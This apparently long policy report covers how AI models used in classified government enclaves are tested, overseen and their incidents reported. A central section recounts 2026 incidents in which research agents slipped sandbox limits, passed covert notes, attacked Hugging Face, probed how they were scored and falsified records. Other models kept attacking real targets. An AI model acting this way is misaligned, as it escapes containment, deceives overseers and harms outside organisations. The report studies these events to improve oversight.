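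The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of 220 harmful ones and made no mistakes on about 80 harmless ones.

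Eighty conversations are few for ruling out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 80 (0.963^80). The classifier raised false alarms in real use, when events in the Middle East led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as talk about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

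The project turned the government's secret knowledge into a form that a company could use without revealing the secrets, an achievement no group of outsiders could have matched. But it protects against strangers misusing a public model, which is a smaller worry where every user has a clearance. Inside a weapons laboratory, only cleared scientists can judge whether the model is right about ageing plutonium. Their expertise is little help, though, in testing whether an agent will exceed its instructions or be misled by a planted document. Most people with experience in that kind of testing work at AI companies, universities and testing institutes.

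Secrecy has another advantage for tests on any subject, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its scores without any gain in ability. A classified test avoids this for as long as it stays secret.

In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow classified testing (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part. The announcement includes no results from classified tests, so it is evidence that CAISI is allowed to run them, but not that they work.

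### Who appoints the testers, and who reads their reports?

A month later the White House gave the central role in secret testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

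The testers cannot stop a release, because the order expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, but that power belongs to the Commerce Department, not the testers.

The order also barely covers models that the government deploys. Those fall under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard test methods for national security AI. Two White House officials review the methods. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use, and the memorandum does not require a tester from outside the government. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or block a system that the armed forces depend on. There are good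 wartime reasons for this, but it also means that a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not switch off its own model.

The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it is also a customer. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", as quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also relays New York Times reporting that the agency uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA is therefore well placed to judge how well a model hacks, but being a customer makes it a less obvious judge of whether it should use the model. The testing programme also has a gap, because the White House told developers that it would not cover open-weight models, which are the ones an agency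 can most easily alter inside an enclave.

Developers may not see the results either, since the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained of "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU, whose AI Office can demand access to models under powers set out in a published law. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reason to inspect models first, but objects to criteria that nobody outside can see. This secrecy affects accuracy as well as fairness, because developers can't point out mistakes in the NSA's scoring without seeing how it was done.

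CAISI had been the more open of the two bodies. In June, the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's role, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's work on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released the testing framework it finished in August. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, addresses the same problem and warns against relying on "institutional faith".

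CAISI's leadership is not secure either. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after officials reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days in the job (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But government testers can still be open. The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, and it published its unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra.

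Testing at the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, is even less independent. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes one team that supplies models tuned for the department and the NNSA and also creates the tools for testing them. AI companies test their own products too, but outsiders then test them as well. The department plans to make its testing tools open, so outsiders could at least check the method.

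### What happened to the Pentagon's independent testers

The United States has tried before to build an independent tester inside a secretive department, the Pentagon. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), after scandals over poor testing of the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Its director needs Senate confirmation and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't go into full production until the office has reported on its tests, but the Pentagon may go ahead even if the report is bad.

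On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to the office. He said that it had redundant functions and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know. When a support contract stopped, staff lost proper access to test data for about two months. They also had fewer of the secure rooms that an enclave's testers would need, which made it harder to oversee classified work.

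The office now oversees fewer weapons programmes, though accounts of the number differ. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August, members of the armed services committees said the oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes to 173. Breaking Defense reported that the list had 173 programmes before the cuts and that 90 were then removed. The lawmakers' version is more likely, because it implies 92 removals, close to the 90 that Breaking Defense reported. The lawmakers also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026.

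There is no public sign that the office tests the AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists AI among the technologies that testers must keep up with, and calls for better facilities to do so. But none of the department-wide or Army programmes it covers is a language model. The GAO auditors also asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes. The office could therefore overlook a chatbot on a secret network, both because the chatbot is classified and because it isn't a conventional weapon.

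Congress made this office independent by law, but one memorandum removed about three-quarters of its posts. Anyone designing an AI tester for an enclave would have to protect its budget and staff as well as its legal status.

### Checks for a project that outsiders can't see

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a more complete set of internal checks. They are meant to reduce the danger if the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at all mental tasks). Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this.

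Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping work, to give leaders some warning. Urgent news would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the government's system for critical intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

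Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the halt in place would require a written justification within the hour, then approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same person, because an air gap rules out a remote switch.

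A civilian board of technical experts would sit above the staff, and Congress would give it the power to block the team's next step. The team would have to present evidence that the next step was safe at four points: before training a model, after the main training, before using the model internally and before giving it access to new systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board's make-up on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US weapons sites and can have no more than three of its five members from one party. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations as long as it responds to them.

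Two more teams inside the project would audit its safety work and estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, with one team for each task. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the matter to a panel from outside their chain of command, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case, and they could appeal.

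| Proposed check | Closest thing in a known enclave |
|---|---|
| Reporting triggers | None made public |
| Halt that any technical employee can call | None made public |
| Board with binding power | None; the nuclear safety board advises on weapons sites such as Los Alamos, but not on AI |
| Specialist audit and risk estimates | General inspectors at the Energy Department and Pentagon, without a dedicated AI team |
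| Dissent channel | The Energy Department has one, though not specifically for AI |

Secret rules may fill some of these gaps, since NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex. Nothing comparable is public for Israel's Unit 8200.

The proposals also fit some enclaves better than others. Los Alamos runs a finished model, so a rule for stopping a training run would be useless there, but the dissent channel and a checkpoint before an AI agent gains access to another system would be useful. The board would be hard to staff anywhere. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from CAISI and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, whose staff would first need clearances.

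The hardest problem is getting the government to comply when the board says no. The paper concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had built the project to beat a rival would be under great pressure to carry on. It might not have to overrule the board if it could cut the board's staff instead.

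### Dissent where disclosure is a crime

An employee who loses an argument about safety at a company can resign and talk about it, though this may breach a contract. Someone in an enclave who describes the same problem to a journalist or an outside evaluator may go to prison. American law provides safer routes, through an agency's inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. But the people who receive these reports are rarely AI specialists, and they can't show the evidence to a specialist who lacks a clearance.

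A dissenter's livelihood also depends on that clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left decisions about clearances largely to the executive branch. Later rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance to punish a lawful complaint, but much of the appeal process takes place inside the government. The law protects contractors, including Los Alamos staff, who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that this is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely the danger is, and suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

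Even lawful dissent can fail to reach the people in charge. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, signed a petition to President Truman about their use. They sent it through official channels, but it did not reach him before the bombs fell on Japan.

Researchers at an ordinary AI company, outside any enclave, can still publicly dispute their employer's account of why it fired them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak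 said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job.

Outsiders can't determine who is right. But both sides could argue their case in public, and METR and lawmakers know there is a dispute to ask about. In an enclave, the entire dispute could be secret, and sharing restricted data with an uncleared METR employee would be a crime whatever the motive. Government staff do have one advantage over the three researchers, an inspector general with a legal right to see the records.

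### How secret review worked for ciphers and bombs

AI enclaves are too new to show whether secret testing catches the important faults. Two older fields have a longer record.

In the early 1990s the NSA designed a secret cipher called Skipjack for the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority recover the key. Critics doubted a cipher they couldn't see, so in 1993 the government gave five outside cryptographers access to it. They studied the design and the NSA's own evaluation, ran some tests, and reported no significant risk that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. They left the rest of the system for a later report.

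In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the rest of the system by experimenting with a prototype device, without knowing how the cipher worked. Each message carried a block of data that let the police find the key, and the receiving device checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. A fake block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user trying random blocks needed about 42 minutes on average to find one that the other device would accept but the police could not use.

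The panel seems to have been right about the cipher itself. After the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. So a few cleared experts can answer the question they are given well, but an outsider with much less access can still find a fault in a part of the system the experts weren't asked about. AI testers should expect similar faults, because a model's behaviour depends on the filters, tools and documents around it. They also can't be as confident as the panel was. A cipher is a short, fixed procedure, and cryptographers agree on what it means to break one, but there is no such definition of failure for a language model, and fine-tuning can change the model in an afternoon.

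Police forces, armies and utilities in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s whose ciphers were secret. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted the ciphers from a radio it had bought. One of them, TEA1, shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits, few enough for an ordinary computer to try every possible key in about a minute. The researchers did not find the same weakness in TEA2, the cipher reserved for European police, but they found flaws elsewhere in TETRA that affected it. The standards body later published the ciphers.

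The weakness in TEA1 was probably deliberate, since export rules at the time limited the strength of encryption. Some insiders must have known about it, but secrecy kept it from the customers, who relied on the cipher for more than 25 years. An agency that received a model from another agency's enclave could be in a similar position, and worse off in one respect, because nobody can buy an enclave's model second-hand and take it apart. But secrecy does less to hide some AI faults from the people affected, because an agent that exceeds its instructions may do visible damage on its own, while a weak cipher works normally until somebody attacks it.

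The best evidence for cleared testers comes from the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The government founded Livermore in 1952, partly as a rival to Los Alamos, and each laboratory reviews the other's designs in secret. The reviewers are experts with their own computer programs and access to the data, and because they work for a competitor, they have a reason to look hard for mistakes. The laboratories must also assess the condition of the weapons each year, and they have teams whose job is to challenge the conclusions. A 2015 National Academies study found that this peer review was healthy, though it raised concerns that the laboratories no longer competed to design complete new weapons.

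This is much closer to real independence than anything announced for AI in an enclave. It is also very expensive because it takes two complete institutions, each with thousands of staff. For decades, nuclear tests could also reveal mistakes that all the designers had made. In 1954 Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and today's reviewers still use the results. AI tests are far cheaper, but a good result doesn't establish how a model will behave elsewhere, particularly if the model can recognise a test. Warhead designs also stay in service for decades, which gives a rival institution time to study them, while a new AI model arrives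 every few months.

The weapons laboratories have given up part of this rivalry in AI, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the Venado supercomputer and the OpenAI model on it. They could restore some of it without building anything. Livermore already has cleared staff and access to the machine, so the Energy Department could pay a team there to attack the systems that Los Alamos builds around the model, and credit the team for every fault it finds.

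## What happens to reports of incidents?

Even good testers miss faults, and some are discovered only when a model does something nobody expected. An incident report describes such an event so that others can learn from it. The best evidence of the value of these reports comes from the summer of 2026, when several companies and one government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real targets on the internet during security tests. None of these incidents took place in an enclave, but the public record is detailed enough to follow a report from the first warning to the repair and work out where an enclave would stop the report.

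### From first warning to repair at OpenAI

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and many were not allowed to reach the internet or each other. But they could all fetch software from a shared internal store, and some learned to use it to leave each other notes and to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note to 12 May and the first internet access to 26 May.

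An internal team noticed both problems in late May, but the managers who later had to respond did not learn how significant they were. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring also detected agents scanning the network on 27 June, and the test continued. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

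Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Its investigators connected the two events the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI missed its chances to stop the tests mainly because the people who saw the early signs and the people who could have intervened had no shared understanding of what was happening. It also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says, with the benefit of hindsight, that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

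OpenAI then let outsiders study its records. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it, using about $400,000 of computing credits. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record on a small scale.

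The outsiders also emphasized a different cause. OpenAI's summary lists looking up solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because they could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI describes this too, but the emphasis affects the choice of fix, since hiding the answers better would not have solved the problem.

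The investigation had limits that an enclave would probably tighten. OpenAI chose the period it covered, could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also say they worry that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

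Besides repairing the software flaws, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, paused some training, and began requiring the reasoning monitor whenever it tested its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes the software store, about one of the flaws the agents had used, so that other customers could get a fix.

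### Did one disclosure lead others to look?

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It told its testing contractor, Irregular, and contacted the organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July.

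The three models were instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic, Irregular and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had all missed them for about three months. Anthropic might eventually have found them without OpenAI's announcement, but nobody was about to find them.

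Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Few organisations could have learned as much from their own records alone. At Anthropic's rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have only about a 19% chance of finding even one incident. If five such developers shared their findings, they would have about a 65% chance of all learning of at least one. Real incidents are less random than this calculation assumes, because one misconfigured system can cause several, but sharing reports has the same advantage. An enclave with few users would have few incidents of its own to learn from.

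The other disclosures have less certain causes.

| Organisation | When it happened | When it became public | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May to July 2026 | 21 July | A security alert, which staff connected to Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April 2026 | 30 July | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing a Claude model | Summer 2026 | 4 August | The institute's routine testing |
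| Meta | Summer 2026 | August | Unclear |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | 9 September | A search of sessions that the first review had left out |
| Google | May 2026 | September | A notice from Irregular in late July |

Google's incident may have come to light indirectly because of OpenAI's. Irregular had also run the Google test, and Anthropic's account mentions that Irregular was conducting its own investigation after the July discovery. If that investigation found the Google incident, one company's disclosure reached a competitor through a shared contractor. The dates fit, but neither company has confirmed the link. Google said that its model, Gemini, stopped in all three organisations it had entered. Raftari notes that Google reportedly did not announce the incident at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Other developers therefore could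 not learn from it until September.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Meta was among the companies whose models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Some researchers at the leading companies told the same outlet that there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes over the summer. Those numbers are a guess, but Anthropic's fourth incident shows how easily a review can miss an escape.

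The disclosures prompted searches and also pointed to problems in how tests are designed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An agent that has an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up will sometimes do something unacceptable to get out of it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to check beforehand that each task has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

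Anthropic also used OpenAI's published details in an experiment, in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. It then put the model in simulations that drew on the OpenAI and UK incidents, and the model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack outside systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that rewarding cheating in training contributed to the real incidents. Without OpenAI's account, Anthropic would have had less information for building the simulations.

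### The same incident in an enclave

If agents on a classified network behaved as OpenAI's did, passing notes and entering systems without permission, an air gap might keep them away from Hugging Face, but it wouldn't protect other machines on the same network. At each step, information would have to move both into and out of the enclave.

| Step | What has trouble getting out | What can get in |
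|---|---|---|
| Detection | Signs of damage that an outside victim or researcher might notice | Published warning signs and monitoring software |
| Logging | Transcripts, which contain the secrets the agent has read | Analysis tools and models, after a security scan |
| Telling the model's maker | Everything, unless officials approve it or the maker has cleared staff | The maker's warnings, but not its engineers' direct inspection |
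| Warning others | Public warnings, and perhaps warnings to other enclaves | Reports published by companies and testers |
| Repair | Evidence of whether the repair worked | New weights or software, once officials approve them |

Developers in an enclave lose the chance that an independent victim will detect an incident they missed. Hugging Face was an outside organisation that could spot an intrusion and announce it. In an enclave, the likely victim is another system belonging to the same agency or a partner, whose staff can't tell the public. They can still raise the alarm internally, and an agency that connects the reports quickly could do better than OpenAI did in June.

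An enclave might do well at logging. US agencies already monitor what people do on classified networks, so many of the records should exist. But this monitoring is mainly designed to catch disloyal employees, and the useful evidence at OpenAI was in the agents' reasoning. Analysing that reasoning at METR's scale means running capable models inside the enclave. The agency's investigators also need enough experience with AI agents to suspect that a transcript may have been falsified.

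According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires that investigators can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In an enclave, cleared investigators could do the first three if the agency agreed. They might still be unable to search the training data, because a company that supplies only a finished model keeps that data elsewhere. The record of what the model did would also be inside the enclave, away from the people who could explain how it learned the behaviour.

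Johnson reports that some critics of METR's role would prefer established cybersecurity firms. Those firms would be easier to bring into an enclave, since many already do classified government work. OpenAI also used one, CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the incident. But Wijk and colleagues were investigating why agents had cooperated and how they had reasoned about the rules, and firms that respond to break-ins don't ordinarily do that kind of work.

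Warning others can conflict with an agency's main job. If AI agents in an enclave discover a flaw in widely used software, the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. OpenAI had no such use for the flaw it reported to JFrog. An intelligence agency might keep such a flaw secret, and would then also have to keep secret how its AI agents found it.

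### When a model's maker can't see it

In March 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, Anthropic told a US court that it could not see the prompts users typed into Claude on classified systems or log in to those systems. It also needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider to update a model there. In April it told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. Newsday reported that Anthropic also said in the filing that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks.

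Anthropic was trying to disprove the claim that it might sabotage military systems, so it had a reason to stress how little it could do. But the Pentagon knew the arrangements well and could have contradicted Anthropic's description in court. Most of the Pentagon's classified AI work has since moved to other suppliers, whose access may differ.

Suppose Anthropic discovers a serious fault in a model that is also running on a classified network. On its public service, it can search its records for examples, add a filter and, if necessary, withdraw the model. On the classified network, it can't do any of these things alone. It can warn the government, but government staff would have to search the logs and decide whether to stop using the model until a fix is ready. The old version could stay in use until Anthropic had produced a corrected one and the government and the cloud provider had each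 approved it for installation.

As Anthropic pointed out in April, the Pentagon can test a model before deployment. Testing helps with faults that testers already know to look for, but it would not have helped with the agent behaviour that companies recognised only in July, unless the Pentagon repeated its tests afterwards.

The situation is worse if the fault first appears on the classified network. Anthropic can't see the prompts or log in, so it learns of the fault only if the government reports it. Until then, the public version of the same model keeps the fault, and hospitals, banks and ordinary users remain at risk. The agency would at least know to be careful, so most of the harm from its silence would fall on people outside the enclave, who can't complain because they don't know about the fault.

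Officials could reduce this problem by telling the supplier's cleared staff. But those staff would then have to persuade uncleared colleagues to change a product without explaining exactly why. This may be manageable for a simple fault, such as a model that ignores a certain kind of instruction. It is much harder if engineers need the original files to reproduce the fault.

### Which reporting channels reach an enclave?

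The leading AI companies share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for safety work. According to FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The paper distinguishes this continuing exchange from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after something has gone wrong. The forum does not handle mandatory reports.

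A government agency could benefit indirectly if a member company fixed a shared weakness before delivering a model, or passed on a warning that the forum's rules allowed it to share. Contributing to the forum would be harder, because a company can share only what it knows, and Anthropic's court statements suggest that it may know almost nothing about how its models behave on secret networks. Cleared employees who do know something can't discuss classified details with competitors.

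Incident reports gained a more direct route to the US government in October 2026. The NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, through CAISI, the standards agency NIST published joint advice on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including limiting agents' access and keeping evidence. The last three are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

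The agencies also define what developers should count. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, whether or not they affect an outsider. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident. Near-misses are worth counting because they are usually more common than disasters and reveal many of the same weaknesses. Nobody was counting such events when OpenAI made its late-May observations, but those observations would probably have qualified as at least a near-miss.

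An enclave can adopt nearly all of this advice. The NSA helped write it and already oversees the security of the government's most sensitive networks. The agency's 2025 guidance on protecting AI data is explicitly meant for owners of national security systems, among others. The exception is sharing information publicly, which an enclave can't do. The advice to notify government also means something different when the operator is a government agency. A company that notifies Washington brings in someone with different interests, but an agency that notifies its own headquarters may not.

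Definitions could also create a gap in reporting. Under the October advice, an agent's action is not a control incident if an adversary's hidden instructions caused it. Intelligence agencies have good reason to expect such instructions in the documents they collect, so they would have to record these cases as cyberattacks. But rules for cyberattacks can fail to cover an agent that misbehaves without being attacked. A 2022 presidential memorandum, for example, required agencies to report cyber incidents on national security systems to the NSA. If an agent uses its legitimate permissions to send a file to the wrong colleague, that may not look like a cyber incident.

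Legal duties on companies add little, since the European and Californian AI laws largely exclude government use for national security. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but in November 2026 the rule putting it into effect was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Meanwhile, CISA publishes a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI-related security information. In slides for a NIST workshop in May, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) proposed a mandatory, federally overseen repository of first-hand and validated reports of AI incidents. An unclassified repository would still leave out incidents in enclaves, unless the government also kept a secret one and moved what it could into the unclassified one.

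Even outside enclaves, nobody has fully settled who should report incidents to whom. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as matters that still need work. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the government's AI Action Plan, which calls for AI incident response in both the public and private sectors. The plan therefore includes government users, but it doesn't give them a working channel for reports.

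### The warning from Leningrad

Secret programmes have failed to pass on safety lessons before. On 30 November 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear power plant were restarting a reactor with few control rods left in its core. Power surged in one part of the core and a fuel channel ruptured, releasing radioactive material. The reactor was an RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986.

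The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, noted in its 1992 report INSAG-7 that some people regarded the Leningrad accident as a precursor to Chernobyl. The lessons from Leningrad led to very limited changes in design and operation, and Chernobyl's operators did not know what had happened there or why. INSAG-7 attributed this to poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants. Leningrad belonged to the ministry that built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and Chernobyl to the one responsible for ordinary power stations.

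Incident reports might not pass between two enclaves even when everyone in both has a clearance. If Los Alamos found a fault in a model that an intelligence agency was also using, the need-to-know rule could prevent it from sharing the details. The supplier might be the only organisation that knew both had the model, and it might not know about the fault.

INSAG-7 also shows that sending out a warning isn't enough. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods to shut down an RBMK could briefly increase its power under some conditions. The designers informed the other plants and said they planned restrictions, but never imposed them. According to INSAG-7, many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Chernobyl's operators had a rule about the minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but they did not understand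 how much safety depended on it. They broke the rule on the night of the explosion, and the emergency shutdown probably triggered the final power surge.

An enclave could make a similar mistake by issuing a rule without describing the incident that prompted it. "Check that every task has a solution" seems like a routine chore to someone who hasn't read what agents did when tasks had none. If a cleared official removes that account to protect a secret, busy staff may feel free to ignore the rule.

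The comparison with Chernobyl has limits. INSAG-7 attributed much of the accident to the reactor's design and to weak safety practice throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, so better-informed operators might not have prevented it. A language model also can't explode, and software is far cheaper to change than a reactor. But organisations can only fix a flaw if they hear about it, and many more of them may share one model than ever shared a reactor design.

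### Public reports still get in, and some reports help attackers

Defenders of enclaves can point out that most of what companies learned in 2026 is public. Staff at Los Alamos can read OpenAI's report on an ordinary computer and search their own logs the same afternoon. Intelligence agencies have also used these lessons publicly. The NSA helped write the American advice, and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic spying agency, published its own guidance on securing AI test environments (Lu 2026, *Safe AI Evaluation*). A United Nations scientific panel published a brief on the OpenAI incident in September.

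This reply is strong for enclaves that run finished commercial models, but weaker for those that fine-tune or train their own. It also depends on others continuing to publish. If every developer read other people's reports and released none, there would soon be no new reports. A few enclaves that publish nothing reduce the supply only a little, but the loss grows if governments move more of the most capable work onto air-gapped systems.

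The other reason for silence is that incident reports can help attackers. OpenAI disclosed that its agents sometimes accepted approval from other agents with no authority to give it. Developers need to know this so they can train agents to be more suspicious, but it would also help anyone who wanted to mislead an agent. An enclave's report could reveal more, such as which model analysts use, what they ask it and how the network is arranged. An enemy could exploit these details while the agency was still waiting for a fix.

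The companies responded to this by publishing in stages and withholding some details. Anthropic named none of the organisations its models had entered and at first promised only one lightly redacted transcript. OpenAI published its full technical report five weeks after its first announcement. People outside the companies wanted more information sooner. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were also pressing for an explanation.

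But Anthropic had started its search the day before that article appeared. Learning that a competitor's models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached real systems was enough to make it check whether its own had done the same. It didn't need the full report or a description of how the attack worked. An agency could often share the same basic facts about an incident without naming the network, the task or the data.

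## Can interpretability tools and safety research cross an air gap?

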